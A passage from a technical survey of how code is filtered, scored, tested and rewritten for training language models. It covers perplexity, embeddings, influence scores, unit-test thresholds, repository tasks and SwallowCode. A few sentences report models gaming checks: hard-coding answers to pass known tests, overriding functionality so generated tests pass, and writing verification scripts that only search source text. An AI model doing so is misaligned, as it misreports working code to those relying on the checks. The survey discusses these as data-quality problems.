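Kotti and colleagues measured how perplexity varies by language, using 18 models and 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects, with 161 files for each of 14 languages. They ranked the languages by median perplexity within each model. Shell was the least predictable in all 18, followed by Perl, R, Ruby and C. Java, Go, C# and PHP were the most predictable.

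A single perplexity threshold would therefore discard more Shell than Java even if the two were equally good. Developers can avoid this by ranking files within each language, as Wei and colleagues did. Collecting more Shell might not close the perplexity gap, because the team found no significant link between a language's perplexity and its share of the training data of LLaMA, the only model for which they could estimate that share. But fourteen languages are too few to rule out a link. Comments had little effect, raising the median file's perplexity by less than 1% in every model.

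Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, tested data filters on 6.3 billion tokens of Dolma, a mixed corpus of mostly web pages and about 13% code. For the perplexity filter, they trained a 137-million-parameter reference model and kept the half of the corpus with perplexity closest to the median. They also tried a filter that needs less computation. It counts how common a document's tokens are in the corpus and discards documents where the average or spread of those frequencies is unusual. The scores below are for 1.5-billion-parameter models and show accuracy above random guessing, in percent.

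| Data | Average over all test categories | Symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 5.8 | 13.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Token-frequency filter | 9.2 | 11.1 |

The perplexity filter improved the average score but cut the symbolic score by 40%. Seo and colleagues think the filters removed small but valuable portions of code and mathematics. This is plausible, although they did not measure how much code each filter removed, and none of the symbolic tests requires the model to write a program.

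When the experiment was repeated on a corpus made almost entirely of GitHub code, perplexity filtering no longer did clear damage. On six symbolic tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 11.2 with the filter and 9.5 without it, while a 137-million-parameter model scored 9.8 with it and 10.2 without. Scores on the three mathematics tests among the six were close to chance, so these results are weak evidence about programming.

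The token-frequency filter can also remove most of the text in a language that is rare in the data. Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese text into English and set the filter to flag 10% of documents. With one part Chinese to a hundred parts English, it flagged nearly all the Chinese. Above 20 parts to a hundred, it flagged about 10% of it, the same as random removal. Turkish showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with half flagged at the lowest proportion. The team considers this an advantage, arguing that a model cannot learn a language from a few scattered examples.

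That argument gets weaker as the corpus grows, since 1% of a trillion tokens is plenty to learn from. The same could happen to a rare programming language, though it probably shares more tokens with common ones than Chinese does with English. Seo and colleagues also found that counting token frequencies on an equal mixture of Dolma and GitHub code helped somewhat, raising the symbolic score from 11.1 to 12.2 and the overall average slightly.

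### Embeddings and artificially damaged code

An embedding filter computes an embedding of every file with a pretrained model. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then picks a set number of starting centres. It repeatedly assigns each file to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its files' embeddings. Files in the same cluster tend to be similar, and a file far from its centre resembles few others.

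Developers disagree about which files to prune. SemDeDup keeps one file from each group of very similar files in a cluster. SSL Prototypes treats the files nearest a cluster's centre as easy and discards them. D4 applies SemDeDup and then SSL Prototypes. All three favour variety, so they would tend to keep a file unlike any other, whether it is a rare algorithm or garbage.

Yang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Data Quality via Synthetic Corruptions*, deliberately corrupted code to find where low-quality code lies in embedding space. They took the Python files in The Stack, applied one of four types of corruption at a time, and computed each file's embedding before and after. Because each corrupted file is compared with its original, differences in style or subject cannot explain a shift in the embedding. They grouped the embeddings into 100 clusters.

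| Damage | Example | Files that moved to another cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets removed | `range(10):` becomes `range(10:` | 77% |
| Variables renamed in places | `counter` becomes `ctr` | 89% |
| Conditions changed | `a == b` becomes `a != b` | 2% |
| Array positions shifted | `array[i]` becomes `array[i+1]` | 23% |

Damaged files tended to move into smaller clusters or away from cluster centres. The team therefore pruned 20% of the 12.6 million files, choosing those in smaller clusters or far from the centres, and continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 67 billion tokens, more than three passes over the data. The scores are pass@1, in percent.

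| Pruning method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 33.4 |
| Random | 24.0 | 31.9 |
| SSL Prototypes | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| SemDeDup | 20.7 | 32.4 |
| D4 | 23.2 | 31.2 |
| Small clusters | 23.2 | 35.0 |
| Far from the centre | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| Both combined | 28.0 | 33.0 |

The combined method gained three points on HumanEval, or five tasks, and lost a little on MBPP. The result depends heavily on how the two criteria are mixed. In the best version, 80% of the pruned files came from small clusters and the rest were files far from a cluster centre. Changing 80% to 70% lowered the HumanEval score from 28.0 to 23.8, which is below the score with no pruning. A real effect would probably not disappear after such a small change, so the gain may be mostly chance. The team also appears to have chosen 80% based on scores on the same two benchmarks.

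The damage experiment is more informative than the training results. Inverting a condition hardly changes the embedding, and a reader would also miss that kind of error. Removing brackets changes it more, but a parser finds missing brackets exactly and with less compute. Renaming variables usually leaves the Python syntactically valid, but a standard linter can still report undefined names.

Broken files tend to end up in small clusters, but most files in small clusters may still work. Suppose 2% of a million files are broken, and a filter that prunes small clusters removes a fifth of all files. If broken files are twice as likely as the average file to be pruned, the filter removes 8,000 broken files along with 192,000 working ones.

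The paper's examples illustrate the risk of losing useful code. The pruned files farthest from their cluster centres were full of meaningless symbols, but the other examples are a set of unit tests for a machine-learning library and a script that seems to belong to a gene-analysis pipeline. Both look like normal professional code on an uncommon subject. Yang and colleagues tested only Python, and in a corpus of many languages the small clusters could well contain the rare languages.

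Clustering took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, and the team estimates that the whole step amounts to about 2% of training time. Later work has tried adding signals specific to code. *MAP4CS* (2026), a method for choosing data to train code search models, combines embeddings with syntax and the match between code and its documentation, on the grounds that general text-pruning measures often do poorly on this task.

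### Influence on a target set

Perplexity and embeddings give only indirect evidence of whether a file will help the model. Influence methods directly estimate how training on one example changes the model's loss on a target set, a small collection of texts that represent what the model should be able to do.

The classical method, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimates what happens to the target loss if one training example x receives slightly more weight:

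change in L(target) per unit of weight = −∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter, so it has 10^18 entries for a model with a billion parameters. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) identifies inverting H as the main obstacle for language models, and approximates the inverse to remove noisy examples from a much smaller kind of dataset.

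A simpler version takes a real training step and measures the result:

I(x) = L(target, before) − L(target, after one training step on x)

The score of a training example x is the drop in target loss after one training step on x. If the loss falls from 0.8000 to 0.7998, the score is +0.0002, which means that x helped. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate η, the score is approximately η × ∇L(target) · ∇L(x), so an example scores high when it moves the parameters in the same direction as the target set would.

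### The 2026 study on code

Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, tested the one-step version on code. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of StarCoder's data, using 560 GPU hours. They built seven target sets, three from HumanEval (Python, Java and C++) and one each from samples of MBPP, DS-1000 (data science), Bird-SQL (databases) and CrossCodeEval. Each set contained up to 200 problems with reference solutions.

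They first checked that loss on these solutions is a fair substitute for running programs. Across 20 saved versions of the model, this loss had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.96 with the real benchmark scores. Loss on ordinary held-out training data had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.54, which supports the earlier warning about judging a model by a random sample of the crawl.

The team then scored 20,000 unseen files, 2,000 from each of ten languages, and continued training the model on either the top half or the bottom half. The top half gave better results on most tasks, averaged over repeated experiments. This shows that the scores carry some information, but the experiment had no randomly chosen group for comparison. The target sets also came from the benchmarks used for testing. The HumanEval set included every problem except those the team judged too complex, so the method chose files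 partly by how well they prepared the model for the test answers.

Which files count as helpful depends strongly on the target:

- Influence scores for the three HumanEval versions had rank correlations above 0.5 with one another, although the languages differ.
- Scores for MBPP, DS-1000 and CrossCodeEval showed no notable agreement with those for HumanEval in Python, although all four use Python.
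- Scores for DS-1000 had negative correlations with the HumanEval versions, from −0.11 to −0.38. A selection that favours HumanEval would tend to remove files that help with data science.

Choosing files by language does not work either. This table gives the average influence of files in some languages on two targets, in units of 0.0001, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Training files | HumanEval Python | Bird-SQL |
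|---|---|---|
| Python | −2.8 (10.4) | +0.5 (11.6) |
| SQL | −0.5 (4.1) | −3.1 (23.6) |
| AppleScript | +0.3 (5.8) | −0.7 (12.9) |

The average Python file harmed performance on Python tasks more than the average file in AppleScript, a little-used language for automating Apple computers. The effects of Python files also varied far more, and SQL files showed the same pattern on the database task. The files that most help and most harm performance on a benchmark are both likely to be in the language it tests.

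A file's influence score also changes as the model learns. The rank correlation between scores at 20 billion and 40 billion training tokens was 0.56, but it fell to 0.26 between 20 billion and 100 billion. Scores were more consistent later in training, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 billion and 100 billion tokens. Files with strongly negative scores stayed negative more reliably than helpful files stayed helpful, which favours using influence to remove the worst files rather than to pick the best.

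Xing and colleagues also computed perplexity for the same 20,000 files, using their own model. Average influence barely differed between perplexity levels, and the pattern changed with the task. For HumanEval in Java, files at both ends of the range tended to help more than those in the middle, which a two-sided cut keeps. For DS-1000, the middle files tended to help more. GPT-4o's ratings of educational value were no better at separating helpful files from harmful ones. Either these filters are poor at finding useful code, or the influence of one training step is too noisy to judge them by. The study did not train models on data selected by perplexity or by rating, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

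### What a score costs

To score a file, the team had to take one training step and then recompute the loss on every target problem, about 1,300 across the seven sets. If each problem is a tenth as long as a training file, and computing the loss takes a third as much compute per token as training, scoring a file would take over 40 times as much compute as training on it, which is too much for a developer with a trillion tokens to filter.

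The usual workaround is to score a sample of files and train a small model to predict the remaining scores. Xing and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa, a small language model, in five rounds of 20,000 scored files each. Its predictions had a rank correlation of at most 0.16 with the true scores, and raising the sample to 80,000 files made almost no difference. The data it selected was not significantly better than random data. *BLISS* (2025) proposes a lighter scoring model for general text, trained alongside a small stand-in for the final model. The failure on code shows that this kind of method needs testing on code before anyone relies on it.

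Xing and colleagues suggest using true influence scores for fine-tuning, where the datasets are small enough to compute them. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) computed such scores for examples that teach step-by-step reasoning, and found that mathematics problems, which a code-only filter would have removed, also contributed to code tasks.

| | What it needs | Cost | Useful code most at risk |
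|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | a reference model, ideally the one in training | 216 GPU-hours for a 6-billion-token corpus in Seo and colleagues' test, mostly to train the reference model | rare languages, unusual domains, and good code that the model already knows |
| Embeddings | an embedding model and a rule about which region to prune | about 2% of training time in Yang and colleagues' test | working code on uncommon subjects |
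| Influence | the model itself and a target set | many times the cost of training on the file | anything that the target set does not represent |

A developer can reduce the errors of an embedding filter by inspecting small clusters before deleting them. The coverage of an influence filter depends on its target set. If that set contains only short Python functions, the scores for build scripts and database migrations don't reflect what a model could learn from them about builds or databases. Averaging over several tasks helps only to the extent that the tasks differ. In the 2026 study, three of the seven tasks in the average were versions of HumanEval, so short functions counted for more than data science and databases combined.

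## Running the code: compilers, unit tests and pass thresholds

None of the filters described so far runs the program it evaluates. Running a program can expose mistakes that rules and scores miss. For example, the *Seed-Coder* function that never reports "Freezing" prints nothing when called with a temperature of −5, so a single call would expose the fault.

### Which code can run

A parser needs only the file to check its syntax. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, also needs the libraries and project files that the code refers to. Running a program requires installing those libraries and supplying an input, and judging the result requires knowing the right answer. A crawl of GitHub provides little of this, and most files in it are parts of a larger project that do nothing by themselves. Pretraining pipelines therefore rarely go beyond a syntax check.

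Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation*, found that many test files failed to run even with the whole project available. They set up a separate environment for each Python repository, installed its listed dependencies, and left out projects without a usable list. Only 46% of the test files written by the projects' developers ran. These tests presumably worked for the developers at some point, so most failures probably came from missing or mismatched software. A filter that required a successful run would have discarded over half of the files, mostly for reasons unrelated to their quality.

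Execution is more practical for synthetic problems, whose solutions are short programs with few external dependencies. It also works for repository tasks, which come from real projects that someone has already set up to run.

The simplest execution filter needs no tests. For *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short Python programs with inputs, which gave about 240,000 examples, and then altered the inputs to make nearly as many more. They discarded examples that crashed, ran too long or produced too much output, which left 84% of the originals and 80% of the altered ones. The model's training task was to predict a program's output, so running the program supplied the right answer, even if the program did nothing useful. The team then applied a difficulty filter. They had a 7-billion-parameter model predict each output ten times and kept the examples it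 got right at most three times, which left 30% of those that had run. In an ablation with 15,000 training examples, this filter improved scores on both benchmarks.

### The threshold and its errors

A model that learns to write programs from descriptions needs solutions that do what the description asks. Developers check this with unit tests, each of which calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Test-based filtering keeps a solution s if

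(tests that s passes) ÷ (all tests for the problem) ≥ τ,

where τ (tau) is the threshold. Most pipelines set τ to 1, so a solution must pass every test.

A language model usually writes the tests, and it is often the same model that wrote the solution. If the model gets a test's expected result wrong, correct solutions will fail that test. Suppose this happens in 2% of the tests for easy problems and 15% of the tests for hard ones, that a wrong solution passes each test half the time, and that the tests are independent. The table gives the chance that a filter keeps each kind of solution under these invented numbers.

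| Tests a solution must pass | Correct, easy problem | Correct, hard problem | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 98% | 85% | 50% |
| 2 of 2 | 96% | 72% | 25% |
| 4 of 4 | 92% | 52% | 6% |
| 3 of 4 | 99.8% | 89% | 31% |
| 8 of 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 6 of 8 | over 99.9% | 89% | 14% |

At τ = 1, each extra test removes more wrong solutions but also more correct ones, mostly for hard problems. Allowing a few failures recovers most of the correct solutions to hard problems, and it reduces precision less when there are more tests. Requiring a solution to pass 3 of 4 tests keeps the same share of correct solutions to hard problems as requiring 6 of 8, but it also keeps more than twice as many wrong solutions.

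### Training on solutions that passed

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) measured how such choices affect a trained model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere. In most experiments, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, tests and solutions, and each run used 70,000 of these synthetic examples. Every run also included the same 70,000 examples from public programming-contest datasets and a small share of tasks unrelated to code. The results are pass@1 averaged over three training runs, and in most cases over six benchmarks.

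With τ at 1, requiring two tests instead of one raised the average score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The share of remaining problems that another model rated as hard shrank as more tests were required. The team then set the mix of difficulty directly, with τ at 0.6. Data with 40% hard and 20% easy problems led to a score 6 points higher than data with 20% hard and 40% easy problems, twice the gain from requiring a second test.

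Better tests helped more than additional simple ones. The team compared three prompts for generating tests, again with τ at 1. The "minimal" prompt contained only the problem and asked for at least three tests. The "structured" prompt added a candidate solution and the existing tests, and asked for about eight tests aimed at unusual inputs. The "contrastive" prompt contained several candidate solutions and asked for tests that would expose their faults. Structured tests led to a model that scored 3 points higher than minimal tests, and contrastive tests added 1 more point. Including a solution in the prompt may also make the expected results more accurate, although the test writer could copy the solution's mistakes.

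Gureja and colleagues also tried six values of the pass threshold τ between 0.1 and 1. Values of 0.6 to 0.8 gave the best results in most languages, and τ = 1 did worse. They report that relaxing the threshold, or having a language model judge the solutions, improved results by 2 to 4 points.

Relaxing the threshold did not help when the tests were weak. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark with 633 tasks in four languages, lowering τ from 1 to 0.7 reduced the score by half a point with minimal tests. It raised the score by one point with structured tests and by somewhat less with contrastive ones. These differences amount to only three to six tasks, so they are modest evidence for the pattern, though the arithmetic in the table makes it plausible. How strict a given τ is also depends on the number of tests. With three tests, a τ of 0.7 requires passing all three, while with eight it allows two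 failures.

A model can also judge solutions by reading them. For each problem, the team had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each pick a solution that looked correct. Training on either selection worked about as well as training on solutions that passed structured tests. The two selections overlapped by only 49%, and each overlapped by about 33% with the selection from the tests. If such different selections give similar models, many of the solutions each filter discards must be about as useful as those it keeps.

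To separate the effect of correctness from the choice of problems, the team collected 41,000 problems that each had one passing and one failing solution. The model trained on the passing solutions scored 3 points higher. This gap is small given that the "correct" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the "incorrect" ones 5%. A solution can fail every test for a trivial reason, such as an unexpected function name, and still contain good code. Both runs used the same contest data, which would also have reduced the difference.

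Junior programmers audited the minimal, model-written tests for 300 Python solutions, of which the tests had accepted 200 and rejected 100. They also wrote more tests, and two senior programmers reviewed their work. Only 21% of the original test suites were correct and complete, while 54% were correct but missed cases. Of the rejected solutions, 49% passed the junior programmers' tests.

Gureja and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.77 between the junior and senior programmers' tests, but 0.07 between the experts' tests and the model-written ones. If the 49% and the 0.07 refer to the same expert tests, about 57% of the accepted solutions passed them. Passing the minimal tests would then be very weak evidence that a solution was correct. The expert tests may have been too strict in places, because the programmers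 were asked to cover unusual inputs and error handling that a problem might not mention.

### Why a correctness filter can bring no gain

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from filtering by model-written tests. They started from 45,000 questions with answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a test for each answer that contained Python. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 examples left after the filter, and another copy on 16,000 random examples. The model trained on filtered data did worse on all three contest benchmarks, scoring 36.0 against 38.5 on LiveCodeBench, 9.4 against 10.7 on CodeElo and 10.4 against 13.5 on CodeForces. The filter kept every answer without Python, so these answers made up a larger share of the filtered data.

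For an earlier version of their dataset, the team checked code answers with tests and mathematics answers against known results. Training on the checked version instead of the unchecked one lowered the average code score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 24.2 to 21.8, but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 43.8 to 45.8. Larger models may benefit more from correct answers, though one comparison at each size can't establish that.

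In their main experiments, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and tried several ways of choosing 31,600 of them, but no filter clearly beat training on all the answers. Selecting questions that a model rated as difficult, or that received long answers, helped more, raising average scores in mathematics and code by 4% to 6%.

Hua and colleagues obtained a similar result on a different task, writing a complete test file for a given source file. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training examples and revised them over five rounds, producing 74,518 examples. The team then made a stricter subset of 45,598, keeping only test files that ran, passed more than 30% of their tests and executed more than 30% of the source file's lines. The table shows, in percent, how a 32-billion-parameter model performed after training on different data. "Planted faults caught" is the share of deliberately introduced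 bugs that its tests detected.

| Training data | Test files that run | Tests that pass | Lines executed | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.3 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 85.0 |
| Developers' own test files | 34.4 | 9.1 | 25.5 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's first drafts | 58.1 | 31.6 | 33.1 | 88.3 |
| Revised drafts, all 74,518 | 68.1 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 88.7 |
| Revised drafts, stricter 45,598 | 71.3 | 34.2 | 41.6 | 96.9 |

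The stricter subset contained much better test files, but training on it brought no significant gain except in planted faults caught. That measure is a poor guide here, because the model trained on developers' own files scored highest on it and worst on everything else. Hua and colleagues point out that the filter reduced the size and diversity of the data, and suggest that the imperfect examples often come from harder tasks.

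These findings are compatible with the 3-point advantage of correct solutions, because both models in that comparison trained on the same problems, while the filters that brought no gain also changed which problems remained. Hard problems have more failing answers, partly because of wrong answers and partly because of faulty tests, so a filter shifts the data towards easy problems. Gureja and colleagues measured a 6-point effect from difficulty and a 3-point effect from correctness, so the loss from removing hard problems can easily cancel the gain from removing wrong answers. Gains will also be small if most of the answers were already right.

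It is therefore safer to use tests to choose among several solutions to a problem than to decide which problems to keep. Keeping more than one solution can also help. Scores improved when Gureja and colleagues trained on two or five solutions per problem instead of one, even though the solutions passed only half of their tests on average.

Cleaning the tests makes a filter reject fewer good solutions, but it can also remove problems. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, cleaned the tests for 12,275 contest problems that came with human-submitted solutions. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and the team sampled 15 candidate tests from each program. They ran the human solutions on every input and kept a test only if the outputs agreed, so no model had to work out the expected result. They also dropped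 tests that caused too many crashes or timeouts, solutions whose results contradicted their recorded verdicts, and problems with few correct solutions or too many wrong ones that passed.

Only 2,723 problems, or 22%, remained. Chambon and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up coverage for cleaner labels. Problems with few correct submissions are probably harder or more obscure than average, so this method may also favour easy problems. It depends on a large stock of human solutions, which most sources of code other than contest sites lack.

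### Wrong solutions that pass

Tests that cover too few cases let wrong solutions through. Suppose a problem asks whether a number is prime and the tests try 7, 8 and 11. A solution that only checks whether the number is odd passes all three, but it wrongly returns true for 9. A solution that returns true for 7 and 11 and false for everything else also passes. A model may write the second kind if it has seen the tests or made several attempts to pass them.

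Errors are harder to catch when one model writes both the solution and the tests. If the model treats 1 as a prime number, its solution and its test will agree, and the faulty example will enter the training data whatever the pass threshold. Tests written by people also miss many errors. The Seed team's HumanEval score, for example, was lower under the more thorough EvalPlus tests.

Model-written tests may also pass without checking the code they are meant to test. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that only about 40–50% of the generated tests were usable. When a test did not compile or run, the model sometimes added a new class that overrode existing functionality instead of correcting the test.

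### Repairing a solution instead of rejecting it

The *Seed-Coder* pipeline recovers some of the difficult fine-tuning examples that its correctness filter would otherwise remove. A model writes a solution together with unit tests, and the pipeline runs both in an isolated sandbox. If a test fails, the model revises the solution until all tests pass or it reaches a maximum number of revisions. The Seed team does not report how many examples this recovered.

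Letting the model revise failed solutions helps keep hard problems in the dataset, but each revision gives a wrong solution another chance to pass. In the earlier illustration, a wrong solution had a 6% chance of passing four tests. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one would pass is about 28%. The risk is greater when the model sees the error messages, because it can then change a correct solution to fit a faulty test.

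Hua and colleagues had a model revise test files instead of solutions. In each round, they ran the file and looked for crashes, failing tests, source lines the tests did not execute, and planted faults the tests missed. They then gave the model the most serious of these problems to fix. Over five rounds, the share of files that ran rose from 46% to 73%, and the average share of passing tests rose from 30% to 57%. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

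As the table above shows, training on the revised files instead of the first drafts raised the share of passing tests from 31.6% to 36.2%. Filtering the revised files afterwards did not raise it further. This result favours repairing files over rejecting them. But the team treated the source file's existing behaviour as correct, so if the source file contained a bug, a successful repair would produce a test that passes only when the bug is present.

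Developers can also have a model rewrite flawed raw files for pretraining, though they can seldom test the result.

### Repository tasks and the projects that install easily

A repository task usually starts from a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that resolves an issue. The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it was before the change, and has to write the fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the pull request, which the model doesn't see.

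Pipelines accept a task only if its tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is applied. This shows that the project runs and that the tests respond to the fix. This requirement also excludes some useful changes, such as pull requests that tidy code or make it faster without changing its results, because ordinary tests pass both before and after them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, applied this rule to five years of GitHub history.

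| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Pull requests from 2021 to 2025 | 33.3 million |
| After removing very large changes and those without tests, and favouring those linked to an issue | about 1 million |
| After building the project and checking the tests | 717,122 |
| With added 2025 pull requests that had no linked issue | 807,693 |

The final collection covers more than 52,000 repositories but only about 2.4% of the original pull requests. Most of the rest were lost before the team tried to run any code.

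For each remaining candidate, a language-model agent installed the project and wrote a script that should fail on the old code and pass on the new. It could switch between the two versions to check its script and had up to 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, this checking raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

An agent can satisfy the fail-then-pass rule without running the project by writing a script that only searches the source code for the new lines. Chen and colleagues had a language model inspect every script and reject such shortcuts. In a trial on 320 pull requests, 85.0% of the scripts from Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied the rule, but only 77.8% also passed the inspection.

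Success in the same trial varied widely by language. The table gives the percentage of pull requests for which each model built a working project with a genuine test script. The team trained the Qwen model for this job.

| Language | Team's Qwen model | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 85 | 95 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 85 | 90 |
| Rust | 83 | 92 |
| Java | 83 | 78 |
| Go | 80 | 83 |
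| C# | 70 | 58 |
| C and C++ | 58 | 53 |

Each figure is based on only about 40 pull requests, so small differences mean little. But C and C++ were the hardest languages for the field as a whole. Their projects often depend on particular compilers and system libraries, which have nothing to do with whether a fix is worth learning from. A pipeline that keeps only code that builds will therefore include too little C and C++ unless the developer corrects for it.

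A project's size and type also affect whether it can be built automatically. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), an automatic builder succeeded on all the small repositories, 83.2% of the medium ones and 57.5% of the large ones. It built 96.9% of the web projects, while data and machine-learning projects were among the most difficult. *RepoLaunch* (2026) instead reports the highest success rates for small and large repositories, and attributes the result for large ones to their tendency to be well documented and maintained. Because the effect of size differs between these studies, developers should measure the losses in their own pipelines.

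Many of these losses come from the tool used to build the code. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) tested two methods on the same 2,377 Python pull requests, all already known to be valid. A method that starts from templates for the build instructions got 2.37 times as many running as an earlier automatic tool. Filtering with the earlier tool would therefore have discarded more than half of the tasks that the newer method recovered.

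### Tests that reject good fixes

The fail-then-pass rule checks the tests against only the original fix, so a different fix may be equally good and still fail. This matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The hidden tests then filter the model's own attempts, usually with τ at 1.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 Python repository tasks. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared every check in the hidden tests with the text of the issue. If either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected such a fix. Of the 2,001 tasks whose checks the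 models assessed, 1,091 (55%) were faulty. In one of them, a test relied on a private method that the issue never mentioned, so a programmer would be very unlikely to pass it without having seen the original fix.

Human review mostly supported the verdicts. Two of the researchers examined 45 suspected checks without knowing the outcome, and for 33 they agreed that neither the issue nor the project determined what the test required.

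Zhang and colleagues show that many of the tasks a model never solves, which developers often drop as too hard, are faulty. In a sample of 512 original tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model failed 77 in all eight attempts. Of those 77, 57 (74%) had tests that rejected good fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. Discarding all 77 would also have removed the 20 in which the audit found no such fault, and these may be the difficult, valid examples that a developer wants to keep.

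Dropping unsolved tasks also misses the most harmful faults. The training method, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same task, and the model learns only if some succeed and others fail. A task that no attempt solves therefore only wastes compute. When the model sometimes solves a faulty task, it is rewarded for fixes that happen to match details missing from the issue. Such tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups from which the model learned.

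To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty, with three runs each. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, and 2.7 points higher on the newer SWE-bench Pro. Replacing the never-solved tasks with others that the model sometimes solved brought no gain on average. Both training sets were the same size, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of having fewer tasks after the audit, which kept 1,087 of the 2,265 usable tasks.

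Part of that loss is avoidable. The team tried to repair faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue without giving away the solution, and 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit. For one task, adding a single sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight. *SWE-ABS* (2026) changes the tests instead, using a language model to loosen checks that reject equivalent fixes and to write new tests that catch wrong ones.

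In the audited tasks, 26% of the distinct passing fixes were also wrong, conservatively counting only those with a program that demonstrated the error. Zhang and colleagues turned these programs into 493 new tests, which caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes. Training with the new tests did not detectably change the scores on either benchmark. However, about three quarters of the wrong fixes still earned a reward, so more thorough tests might have had an effect.

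## Rewriting flawed code instead of discarding it

If a file has sound logic but one-letter variable names and a missing bracket, a filter can only keep it with its flaws or drop it and lose the logic. A developer can instead have a language model repair the code, rename its variables, document it or restructure it, and then train on the new version.

Rewriting code instead of discarding it could raise precision without lowering coverage, since a flawed file becomes a good one and stays in the data. But a rewritten file can lose whatever made the original worth learning from, and counting the files kept would not reveal that loss.

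### Cleaning contest solutions

The method goes back to Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators*, who worked on solutions to programming-contest problems. Such programs are usually correct but hard to read. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed each one in three steps:

1. It renamed the variables to describe what they hold.
2. It split the program into small helper functions.
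3. It summarised those functions in plain English, and the summary went at the top of the program as a plan.

After the renaming and splitting steps, the team ran the new program on the problem's test cases. If it failed, the model tried again, up to five times. Of 98,582 programs from the CodeContests collection, 92,675 (94%) passed after rewriting. When the same model tried to solve the problems from scratch, it solved only about half of them. Editing a program is easier than writing one, so a model can clean code that it could not have written.

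The check is only as reliable as the tests. CodeContests training problems have a median of 200 test cases, but most of the problems from APPS, the team's other source, have a median of one.

Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama on each version of the data. On 702 introductory APPS problems, pass@1 was 18.7% with the original programs, 19.2% after renaming and 22.7% after splitting programs into functions, which produced nearly all of the gain. Adding the plans lowered pass@1 slightly to 22.1%. Training on solutions that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written from scratch gave 21.1%. Fine-tuning on about 15% of the cleaned data matched the results from the whole original set.

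### SwallowCode

Ordinary files on GitHub rarely come with tests. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, rewrote them anyway, to make a pretraining dataset of 16.1 billion tokens called SwallowCode. They started from about 41 million Python files in The Stack v2 and put them through four steps:

1. Syntax check. Files that Python 3.10 could not compile went out, which left about 37 million.
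2. Linter filter. A linter is a program that looks for likely mistakes and poor style. The team dropped files that the linter pylint scored below 7 out of 10, which left 24.1 million. It first multiplied each score by the share of the file's tokens that are not comments, so a file rated 7.5 fails if a tenth of its tokens are comments.
3. Style rewrite. Llama 3.3 70B received each file with ten criteria based on Google's Python style guide. It rated the file, suggested improvements and wrote a better version, and the pipeline kept only the code.
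4. Self-containment rewrite. The same model removed dependencies on outside code, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial scripts into something "more educational and useful".

Fujii and colleagues also tried filtering by score instead of rewriting. Llama 3.3 70B rated the files that had passed the linter on the same ten criteria, and the team dropped those that scored below 6.

To test each step, they continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B for about 50 billion tokens. About 8 billion of these were Python from the dataset under test, and the rest were mostly Japanese and English text. Scores are pass@1 percentages.

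| Python data | HumanEval | HumanEval with EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| After the syntax check | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| After the linter filter | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Linter filter, then scoring filter | 39.5 | 34.0 |
| Linter filter, then style rewrite | 48.6 | 41.1 |
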